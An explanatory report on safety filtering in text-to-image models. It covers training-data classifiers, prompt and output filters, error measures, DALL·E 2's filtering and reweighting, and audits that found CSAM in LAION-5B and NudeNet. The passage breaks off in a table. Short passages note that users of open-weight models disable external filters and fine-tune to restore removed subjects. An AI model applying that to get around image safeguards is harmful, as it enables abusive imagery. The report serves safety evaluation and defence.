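# Filtering training data, prompts and outputs in text-to-image models, and verifying that the filters work

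## How a text-to-image system works and where filters sit

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, after learning from a large collection of captioned images. These models are now built into chatbots and design software. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's services.

Developers filter mainly for sexual images of real people made without their consent, child sexual abuse material (CSAM, illegal to make or possess in most countries), graphic violence, hateful imagery, and political deception, such as a realistic photograph of an event that never happened. Policies differ on other content. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from Runway, which sells image and video generators, excludes sexual content from training data whether it shows minors or adults. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the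 safety document for the image generator in ChatGPT, gives sexual content involving minors as its example of what classifiers help to keep out, and contains no equivalent statement about adults. Lists can also differ within one company. The same card reports test results for political images, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which documents a free classifier that other firms can build into their products, lists thirteen categories, none of them for politics. A fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs may therefore break one policy and not another, so any count of "harmful" images depends on the policy used.

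### From captioned images to a picture

The images and captions used for training come mostly from the web. In the survey *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) attributes the field's progress over the past decade partly to the supply of image-text pairs from social media and the wider internet. The training set in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) holds 137 million pairs from public datasets, after the developers removed pairs with NSFW text ("not safe for work", mostly sexual material), low resolution, poor visual quality or captions that did not fit the image. They also had another model write new captions for the images scraped from the web, because the text that website owners attach to images often describes them poorly.

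Many systems learn from such pairs by diffusion. The procedure, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, starts with a training image x₀ and its caption. The developer's software adds random noise ε to the image, which gives a spoiled version x_t, where t stands for the amount of noise. A neural network then has to predict the noise from the spoiled image and the caption. Training adjusts the network's parameters, known as its weights, to shrink the squared error

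‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where c is the caption in numerical form and ε_θ is the network's prediction. A network that can pick out the noise in a spoiled photograph of a lighthouse, given the word "lighthouse", has in effect learned what lighthouses look like.

To make a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, guided by the prompt. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture on each run. This makes filters harder to test, because one harmless picture does not show that a prompt will always give harmless pictures.

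*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) divides a system of this kind into three parts. The text encoder turns the prompt into the numbers c. The denoising network generates the image. An autoencoder compresses images so that the generator can work on a small numerical summary, then expands the result into pixels. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) describes other designs, in which the generator predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word, or learns a more direct path from noise to picture. All these designs keep the split between text encoder and generator. According to the paper, none of them has an explicit representation of a rule such as "exactly four objects"; every requirement has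 to emerge from a learned mapping between text and pixels. The same presumably applies to "no nudity". A developer can't switch a subject off with a line of code inside the generator, which is a large part of why filters sit around it.

Training all three blocks from scratch is expensive, so developers commonly take the text encoder and the autoencoder ready-made and train only the generator. The encoder has then learned from other data, which the developer of the image model may never have filtered, and what it learned can carry over to the finished system. For example, the text-to-image model *Lens* (2026), which uses an existing language model as its encoder, was trained only on English captions but could also handle prompts in other languages. Cleaning the image data does not change what the encoder has already learned. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) found that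 such cleaning lowers the share of unsafe pictures but does not eliminate them, and that the choice of encoder also matters.

### One request, three filters

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a book cover showing a wounded knight on a battlefield. Long before the request arrived, OpenAI ran classifiers over the training data to prevent or reduce the use of harmful images. This first step is called training data filtering. OpenAI does not give the details in its card, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that developers of text-to-image models usually do not disclose much about their data. In that paper, the researchers filtered images from LAION, a family of public datasets whose images come with an NSFW score. They kept only images that scored below 0.2, which made up over 90% of the collection they used.

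The second filter acts when the request arrives. A language model checks the knight prompt against OpenAI's policies, and the service refuses the request if the check finds a violation. Otherwise, the request goes to the image system, where another model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the text again along with any pictures the user has uploaded. This report counts both checks as prompt filters because they can stop a request before the system generates an image.

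The generator then draws the knight, and the third filter, the output filter, checks the image before the user sees it. If the wound is gory enough to break the policy on violence, the service withholds the image. An output filter costs more than a prompt filter because the company has already paid to generate the image, but it can catch harm that the prompt gave no sign of. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) cites earlier research in which seemingly safe prompts led to harmful images.

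Filters at all three positions tend to work in a similar way inside. A program computes a number for the item and compares it with a cut-off, the classification threshold. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives a general form for prompt filters. Let f(p) be the text encoder's numbers for a prompt p, let P be a list of prompts with unsafe concepts, and let d measure how far apart two sets of numbers lie. The filter discards p if

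d(f(p), f(p\*)) < τ for at least one p\* in P

and allows it otherwise. The threshold τ is a choice. A larger τ makes the filter stricter, because it then discards prompts that resemble the unsafe ones only loosely.

The classifier in OpenAI's developer document returns both a score for each category and a yes-or-no flag. It accepts images as well as text, but seven of its thirteen categories, including hate, apply only to text. A firm that used it as its only output filter would therefore not be able to check whether a finished picture is hateful. For CSAM, companies pair classifiers with a tool that compares an image with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have already verified. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classifier is used to detect novel images, which have no existing fingerprint.

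### What is left when the weights are public

The system described so far runs entirely on the company's own computers. A closed-weight model always runs this way. Users send prompts and receive pictures, and the company keeps the parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them.

Prompt filters and output filters are usually separate programs next to the generator. They don't reliably stay in place once the model is released, since people who run it themselves decide which programs to run with it. Giakoumoglou and colleagues list disabling external safety mechanisms among the ways users get around safeguards, and say such circumvention is often trivial. The effect of training data filtering is in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it. The same holds for safety fine-tuning, in which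 a developer trains a finished model further so that it avoids unsafe content.

But a user who has the weights can also fine-tune the model on a smaller set of images that the developer had removed. Creţu and colleagues showed that this can bring back a filtered subject even if the original filtering was perfect. They conclude that the filtering they studied, which removed pictures of children, gives open-weight models no protection and closed-weight models limited protection. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, so the distinction between the two classes is not always sharp.

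Filtering the training data has another weakness, unrelated to release, because models can combine things they learned separately. A model that has seen foxes in some pictures and umbrellas in others can draw a fox under an umbrella. For the same reason, a model may still be able to produce harmful images even if every harmful image was removed from its training data. The developer therefore also has to decide which harmless components of such images to remove, and the model then gets worse at drawing those.

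### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can fail by letting a harmful item through or by stopping a harmless one. Four measures describe this.

- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the filter catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful.
- Over-refusal is the refusal of requests that the developer's own policy allows.

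Over-refusal is similar to a false positive, but it describes the behavior of the whole system, and it depends on the policy. For example, refusing to draw a living president at a desk is an error unless the company bans all pictures of living politicians. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to reject, found widespread over-refusal among leading models and a trade-off between reducing it and safety. The trade-off comes partly from the filter's threshold, because raising the harm score needed to flag something lowers the false positive rate but usually lowers recall too.

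Precision behaves less intuitively than the others when the harm is rare. Take an invented output filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and suppose that 1 image in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million images, the filter would sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

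Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, a precision of about 0.9%. For every harmful picture it catches, the filter stops about 105 harmless ones. Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic or, by ordinary standards, with the filter. Harmless images are so much more common that 1% of them swamps 95% of the harmful ones. In general, with π for the share of harmful items,

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)).

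The false positive rate would have to drop from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 10,500 for half of the flags to be correct at the same recall.

The formula also shows that precision depends on how common harmful images are in the test set. If a developer tests this same filter on a set in which half of the images are harmful, its precision is 99%, which is correct for that set but misleading if harmful images are rare in real use. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on this mix, as long as the test images resemble the real ones, so a reader who has both, and an estimate of how rare harmful images are, can calculate precision and accuracy. Precision or accuracy alone is not enough to calculate the other figures. Rodriguez and colleagues argue for publishing such figures because organisations need them to decide where to set a threshold and when to bring in human reviewers.

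How much a mistake matters depends on where the filter sits. If the hypothetical filter checked 4 billion generated images a week, it would wrongly withhold about 40 million and let 20,000 harmful ones through. If it checked a training set of a billion images with the same share of harmful ones, it would remove about 10 million harmless images, which the developer may hardly miss, and leave 5,000 harmful ones in the data. A sensible developer would therefore filter more strictly before training than before display, though a strict data filter can also remove whole subjects that the model ought to know.

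### What an outside tester can reach

People outside the company who want to check its safety claims may have access to the public service, the model weights, the training data, or a combination. With most commercial generators, they have access only to the service.

A test through the service is a black-box test, in which the tester sends prompts and records the responses. It measures what users get with all the filters in place, but is much less good at explaining a result. When no picture comes back, the tester often cannot tell whether a prompt filter or an output filter intervened. Because blocked images stay hidden, the tester also cannot measure the recall of the output filter alone. The company can also change its filters at any time after the test.

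Small samples can also miss failures. If 1 request in 1,000 of a certain kind yields a harmful picture, a tester who sends 1,000 independent requests still has a 37% chance of seeing none (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A black-box test can prove that a filter fails, but it cannot prove that no failing prompt exists because, as Creţu and colleagues point out, that would require trying every possible prompt with every possible starting noise.

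With access to the weights, often called white-box access, a tester can run the generator without the filters and see what filtering the training data achieved by itself. The tester can also fix the starting noise, repeat a run exactly, and measure how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a safeguard. The company's prompt and output filters are separate from the weights, so the tester does not get them unless the company publishes them too. The weights also provide no simple way to count what was in the training set.

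To measure how well a training-data filter works, an outside tester needs access to the data. The tester can run a second classifier on the images and captions that the filter let through, check a random sample by eye, and estimate how many harmful images the filter missed. Recall also depends on how many harmful images the filter caught, so the developer must also share the images that the filter removed. With both sets, the tester can estimate recall, precision and the false positive rate. This is harder for CSAM, because in most countries a tester who searched a dataset for such images and kept any they found would be committing a crime.

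## DALL·E 2: classifiers that removed violent and sexual images before training

In April 2022 OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited group of users. That year it also published an account of how it had filtered the model's training data, the fullest description of such a filter that a leading company had given. The data consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and the filter targeted graphic violence and sexual content. OpenAI kept the dataset confidential, so outsiders cannot verify the account.

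### Building the classifiers

OpenAI first wrote a specification of what belonged in each category. Staff then collected a few hundred positive and negative examples per category and used them to train a first classifier. A few hundred examples cannot represent the variety in hundreds of millions of images, so OpenAI improved the classifier through active learning, which uses the current version to help choose the next images for people to label. Labelling random images would have wasted most of the effort, since nearly all of them are harmless and easy to recognise as harmless.

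To reduce false positives, the team set the classifier's threshold so that it flagged almost every harmful image, along with many harmless ones, and then had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the labels provided examples of false positives for training the classifier, and the labellers saw fewer disturbing pictures. But labelling flagged images doesn't help find the harmful ones that a classifier misses.

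To find harmful images that the classifier missed, OpenAI used cross-validation. It split its labelled images into training and test portions in many different ways and trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, to see which harmful images they tended to classify as harmless. Software then searched the unlabelled collection for the nearest neighbours of these missed images, the pictures most similar to them by a numerical description of their appearance. People labelled the neighbours, and OpenAI trained the classifier on the new labels. If the classifier kept missing fights in dim light, for instance, the search would find more dim scenes, some with fights and some without. With enough processors, a round took minutes. However, the search started from labelled images, so it had no starting point for a kind of harmful image that nobody had labelled.

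Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers over the whole dataset with a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It reasoned that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it new things later with more data. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy. Precision was therefore below 50%, and the false positive rate was between about 2.5% and 5%. The recall can't be calculated from these figures, and OpenAI did not publish it.

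### Error figures from an earlier filter

OpenAI had been more specific about an earlier version. *GLIDE* (2021) describes how the company filtered images of people, violent objects and hate symbols out of the training data for a small model it released to the public. To build the people filter, the developers labelled several thousand random images and trained a classifier on features from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They tuned the classifier to miss fewer than 1% of the images with people. They then ran it on another 1,024 images and found no people in the ones it had passed. The violence filter also missed nothing in a batch of 1,024.

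The result for people is the stronger evidence, because people are common in pictures from the web. The result for violence is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report how many violent images the batch contained. If 1% were violent, or about ten images, a filter that misses one violent image in ten would still have had a 35% chance of catching them all (0.9 to the power of 10).

Hate symbols were even harder to filter. The developers found very few in their own data, so they used a search engine to collect pictures of the swastika and the Confederate flag and tuned the filter on those. They thought other hateful symbols had probably stayed in the training data.

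### Two models trained alike

To check the DALL·E 2 filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. This is a good design because the data is the only planned difference. When prompted for explicit or graphic content, the model trained on filtered data "generally produced less" of it.

OpenAI published no rates for either model, so readers can't tell how much explicit output fell. In the same account, it did publish counts for a different problem, how often a model reproduced its training images. The company generated pictures for 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred true duplicates. It then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, and found no copies when it repeated the test. It could have done a similar count for violent and sexual pictures. Friedrich and colleagues published a controlled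 measurement of that kind in 2026.

The comparison also showed that the filtered model had lost some subjects that were not graphic. According to an OpenAI caption reproduced in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* (Bouchard, 2022), the filtered model almost never drew guns when given the prompt "military protest". A filter tuned for high recall will remove many images that only resemble the ones it targets.

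*GLIDE* had reported a less obvious loss from filtering. It compared two small models with the same settings, and the one trained on filtered data was worse at drawing an orange triangle and the recycling symbol. No filter had targeted either, and the paper suggested that the smaller dataset might be the cause. *GLIDE* also paired the filtered model with a version of CLIP trained on unfiltered data, which steered the picture toward the prompt. The pair could produce some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery, although the filtered model alone had produced no recognisable people in the paper's tests. This was an early example of the problem with ready-made text encoders.

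### Fewer women in the data

OpenAI most closely examined filtering's side effect on gender representation. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated men almost exclusively.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The dataset might show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more images of women. Or the classifiers might be biased, and wrongly flag harmless images of women more often than those of men.

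An audit of other classifiers supports the second explanation. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used classifiers on photographs that contained people but nothing unsafe. All three wrongly flagged women more often than men. The largest gap was 17.9 percentage points, on a set of about 11,000 images from the web, and most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. The classifier with that gap flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so a test on landscapes and objects would have missed the problem. The audit did not include OpenAI's classifiers, and both explanations could be true of DALL·E 2.

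To measure the effect across the dataset, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters used only the images, so the captions were a separate check. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14%, and that of "man" by 6%.

These figures don't by themselves explain why women nearly vanished from pictures of chief executives. If both words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have gone from 50% of the mentions to about 48%. The filter may have removed an unusually large share of certain kinds of pictures of women, which an overall count would hide. The generation method could also have contributed. *GLIDE* reports that classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making a picture follow its prompt more closely, amplified the model's biases.

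Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that OpenAI's researchers wanted to remove sexual content partly because it could harm women disproportionately, but it described the resulting lack of women as another harm, "erasure".

### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI changed how much each remaining image counted in training, without putting the removed images back. It illustrated the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, the remaining data is two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Multiplying the training error on every dog picture by 2 restores the balance and has the same effect as showing the model each dog picture twice.

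In a real dataset nobody can list every category that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to find the weights, an approach it compared to the one in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019), a paper on getting fair output from biased data without labels for the bias. The classifier saw images drawn equally from the unfiltered and the filtered datasets, and estimated which of the two each image had come from. The weight of an image x was

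w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of this kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so each remaining one has to count four times.

The formula gives the right answer for the cats and dogs. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so a dog picture gets a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. A cat picture gets (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75. Each dog picture therefore counts twice as much as each cat picture.

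The method fails if this classifier is too good. If it learned the filter's exact rule, every remaining image would get the same weight, 0.95, because each appears in both datasets and the filtered one has 5% fewer images. The weighting would then have no effect. OpenAI avoided this by using a simple classifier, a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model. It could recognise broad categories that the filters had made less common, but could not reliably predict whether the filters would remove a particular image.

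OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights. On the examples of bias found earlier, its pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model, though OpenAI again gave no rates for them. The company also recounted the words in the captions, multiplying each mention by the weight of its image. The 14% drop for "woman" shrank to 1%, and the 6% drop for "man" became a 1% rise. (OpenAI names the two words in the opposite order when it reports this result, but the old values next to them make clear which is which.)

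Reweighting can only amplify images that remain in the dataset, so it can't restore a subject that the filter removed completely. It is also designed to reproduce the unfiltered data, in which chief executives were already mostly men. OpenAI acknowledged this and left the original bias outside the scope of this work.

Outside researchers later found that DALL·E 2 still drew far fewer women than men. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated portraits for 146 occupations and had another model caption them. Of the captions that mentioned gender, about 20% mentioned a woman, whereas women made up 47% of workers in these occupations in US labour statistics. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, the shares were 38% and 33%. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from the training data, because they could use DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's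 service and could not control for hidden prompt changes or other filtering.

*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) later reported a result in the opposite direction for one occupation. OpenAI's model drew women in 78% of its pictures of a CEO, while the three other models drew men in 98% to 100% of theirs. The study tested the models as black boxes, so it could not determine what caused the reversal.

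### DALL·E 3 and the system cards that followed

With the next model, OpenAI partly reversed its decision to favour recall. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes looser broad filters for sexual and violent images and narrower filters for especially important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI loosened the broad filters to keep more images for training and to reduce the bias against generating women, who were overrepresented in the images that the sexual content filter removed.

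An early version of the model trained on the filtered data could still make racy pictures, sometimes from innocent prompts such as a request for someone enjoying a picnic in a park. OpenAI observed this for all genders but especially for women. It added a classifier to check finished images. When the classifier flagged a picture, the system generated it again, using the classifier's score to steer away from racy content. At launch, the rate of racy pictures was 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke unintended ones.

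OpenAI reported that this output classifier caught 93.9% of the racy images in a benchmark from the early trial of DALL·E 3 and had a false positive rate of 10.4% on another benchmark. The card does not include such figures for the data filters, the number of images they removed, or how far the bias fell after OpenAI loosened them.

Later cards contain less about the training data. The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers it in one paragraph, which includes the safety classifiers, "rigorous filtering" and steps to reduce personal information. Much of this is standard text, and nearly the same paragraph appears in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator. The 2026 card includes test results for the prompt and output checks, but not the share of training images removed, the threshold, any error rate for the data filter, or a comparison with a model trained on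 unfiltered data. There is also no information on whether OpenAI still reweights the remaining images.

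## LAION-5B: a public dataset whose filtering outsiders could check

Readers of OpenAI's accounts have to take its data filtering on trust. LAION-5B is one of the few datasets of its size whose filtering outsiders could check. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022, and researchers could download all 5.85 billion entries along with the scores from LAION's own filters. Each entry is a web link and a caption, so anyone training a model on the dataset has to download the images separately.

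### What LAION removed and what it only labelled

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected images with alt-text, the description that website owners add for people who can't see a picture. OpenAI's CLIP model then turned each image and each caption into a list of numbers, u and v, and the software computed their cosine similarity:

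(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

LAION scored how well each caption fit its image and discarded English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. This step tested only whether the image and caption matched, so an abusive picture with an accurate caption would pass.

The paper's only sentence on filtering illegal content says that the team used CLIP's numbers to find such images. David Thiel, who later audited the dataset at Stanford, explained to Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that LAION had written a list of keywords and removed images that its software matched to them. Thiel thought some of the keywords made little sense, because they were legal terms that an image model hasn't really learned. He also said that LAION could have removed every known CSAM image during collection if it had worked with a child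 safety organisation. Such organisations keep lists of known images, and neither the paper nor Thiel mentions LAION using such a list at release.

LAION deliberately kept legal but offensive material and labelled it. One classifier gave each image a score between 0 and 1 for sexual content, often written p_unsafe, and flagged about 3% of the images. Another detected other inappropriate content. Whoever trained a model on LAION-5B therefore had to choose the threshold for excluding images. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that the labels were imperfect, recommended the dataset only for academic research, and asked model developers to state which parts they used.

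### Two choices of threshold for Stable Diffusion

The first widely used versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad selection of the dataset, including images with high scores. According to Thiel, most of the CSAM he later found scored above 0.9, so even a loose threshold would have excluded most of it.

Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 much more strictly, using a p_unsafe cut-off of 0.1 according to the model card. The model could still produce explicit pictures. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota and colleagues ran it on a public collection of risky prompts, and the nudity detector NudeNet found exposed body parts in some of the results. The training-data filter may have missed some explicit images, or the model may have combined things it had learned from harmless ones. The test could not distinguish between these causes.

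For version 2.1, Stability AI fine-tuned the model with a cut-off of 0.98, which let most of the excluded images back in. Many users still preferred the older, less filtered models, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained the most popular for making explicit images.

### How hash matching works

Hash matching only checks whether a picture is already on a list, whereas a classifier estimates what the picture shows. A hash is a short string that software computes from an image, so an organisation can share its list of hashes without sharing the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of CSAM, both hold such lists.

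A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on the exact contents of the file. If someone changes one pixel or saves the picture at a different quality, the hash is completely different.

A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. The most widely used tool for detecting CSAM is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), it applies a filter to the image, divides it into parts and takes measurements that form a list of numbers. It then compares this list with those in the catalogue and reports a match if the distance to any entry is at most a threshold τ.

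A much simpler perceptual hash shows why small edits don't prevent a match. A program could shrink a photograph to an 8 by 8 grid, then write 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each darker one, producing a 64-digit hash. Compressing the photograph or adding a small logo would flip perhaps three digits, while an unrelated photograph would differ in about 32. With τ set at 6, the program would match the edited copy but not the unrelated photograph. A larger τ would catch heavier edits but also produce more false matches, and even very rare false matches can add up in a scan of billions of images.

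Neither kind of hash can find an image that nobody has catalogued. A new photograph of abuse has its own pattern of light and dark, which may not be close to that of any image on the list. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) notes that a system based on PhotoDNA therefore needs people to label new material.

### The Stanford audit

Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms. He began the work in September 2023, after an outsider reported suspicious entries in LAION-5B and saw no action. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, a search for similar images, and classifiers.

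The researchers could not legally look at the material, so they sent links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each image and compared it with known CSAM without Stanford's computers ever downloading it. By default, the service accepted only about five queries a second. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years.

Thiel therefore started with the images that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. When PhotoDNA reported a match, the team passed the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images. They confirmed correct matches, rejected false ones and marked cases where they could not judge the person's age. The next step relied on the confirmed matches, and Thiel said that a wrong one, such as a photo of a toaster, would have misdirected the search.

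That step was a nearest-neighbour search, as in OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2, but it started from the CLIP numbers of each confirmed image. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the counts for one segment of the dataset. From 27 matches, the search produced 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of those 1,954, or about 4.5%. The 88 included 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

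To look for uncatalogued material, the team ran images PhotoDNA had not recognised through a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian Centre. Finally, they compared a list of cryptographic hashes from NCMEC with the file hashes in the dataset's metadata. This missed altered copies, but it worked even if the image was no longer online.

The audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The confirmed cases are about 1 in 5.8 million entries. Some were on large platforms such as Reddit and WordPress. Thiel suggested that these platforms check images when users upload them, so they can miss any posted before the checks began or before a child safety organisation had catalogued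 them.

The count is a minimum. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, and a developer who had downloaded the dataset earlier might have received those images. The report calls the result a "significant undercount" and also attributes this to incomplete hash lists and inaccurate classifiers. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times as high. The search also started with high scores, which made it less likely to find CSAM that LAION's classifier had rated as safe. The audit could not measure the recall of LAION's original filter.

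It is also unclear how much these images changed what Stable Diffusion could draw. The report judged that they probably had some influence, but did not conclude that CSAM in the data had a drastic effect beyond the model's ability to combine children with sexual content. It raised particular concern about repeated images, which could make a model more likely to reproduce a particular victim's likeness.

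### What Re-LAION-5B removed

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. Deleting the illegal links and publishing the rest would have let anyone with an old copy compare the two versions and obtain a list of links to CSAM.

In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, that avoided this by also removing tens of millions of other entries. To find the illegal links, LAION used MD5 and SHA-1 hashes that it had computed in early 2023 to detect whether someone had replaced the image behind a link. It could therefore compare hashes with hashes, without opening any of the links.

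| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel, Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches overlap, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all, including the 1,008 from the audit. At most 1,147 of these matched the two child protection organisations' lists, so at least 1,089 matched only the Stanford list. Exact matching against more than 16 million hashes therefore missed about half of the suspected links that LAION eventually removed.

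LAION then made broader cuts and published two versions. For the first version, research, it removed about 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 for p_unsafe and also triggered a keyword filter. It chose this threshold because nearly all the matches it had examined scored above 0.99 and, it said, none scored below 0.95. However, according to the same announcement, Thiel had supplied hashes for 92 samples below 0.95, which a filter based on that score alone would have missed. For the second version, research-safe, LAION lowered the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most sexual content, which brought the total removed to about 176 million. LAION gives the size of the new dataset as 5.53 billion entries, about 320 million fewer than the original, and these cuts don't fully explain the difference.

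LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands of CSAM links. It is an upper bound only for links that these lists could identify. The lists would miss a catalogued picture that someone had resized, because its MD5 hash would be different, and any picture that had not been catalogued. But some of the 2,236 links may be dead or lead to legal images, since LAION did not open them. The new count does not rule out Thiel's guess of two to five times the confirmed number, which would be roughly 2,000 to 5,000.

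Cleaning the dataset also did not change models already trained on it. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted download sites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion that had no safeguards.

### CSAM in the data behind a nudity detector

The data used to train filters can contain the same material. In 2025 the Canadian Centre examined the NudeNet dataset, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The images came from social media, image hosts and adult websites, and the dataset had been available for download since June 2019.

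The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the Centre used hash matching and manual review to find nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors in a dataset of nudity. More than 120 showed victims who had already been identified or were known to the authorities. The rate was about 1 image in 1,000, thousands of times the rate that Stanford confirmed in LAION-5B, although the categories differ and a dataset of nudity is more likely to contain such images. The Centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so this count may also be low.

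It also found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of 50 works sampled, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. After the Centre sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available from the site that had distributed the dataset, but researchers may still have copies.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon found a larger number when it checked its own data. In 2025 it scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models, removed 1,098,047 items as possible CSAM, and reported them to NCMEC. Amazon and all its subsidiaries had filed 64,195 reports the year before, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), and the head of NCMEC's reporting line called the new volume "an outlier".

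Almost all of these reports were wrong. Amazon (2026) disclosed in a letter to the US Senate that its staff had reviewed the items and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, which means its scan had a precision of 0.4%. The company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

Amazon said it was looking for known CSAM and had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that too loose a threshold can produce false matches. The false positive rate may still have been tiny. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 harmless item in 1,800. False matches outnumbered real ones by 250 to 1 because confirmed CSAM was so rare, at most about 2 items per million.

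For cleaning training data, this was a reasonable choice. Sending the same results to NCMEC was much more burdensome, because its staff and the police had to deal with the reports. The reports contained no location or suspect information that the police could act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The committee later announced that Amazon's staff now confirm a match before the company reports it, and that the reports include the image's web address.

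### How much of the 2025 rise came from training data

The number of reports to NCMEC that companies or the public connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The total includes Amazon's reports because its staff or software ticked the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form. Companies tick that box for very different reasons, such as when a user generates an abusive image or when a scan finds an old photograph in training data.

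This caused months of confusion. NCMEC had received 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Pfefferkorn writes that newspapers and lawmakers took the total as evidence of a very large number of AI-generated images. Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

The full-year figures, in NCMEC's categories, are:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports | Share of 1.5 million |
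|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | 73% |
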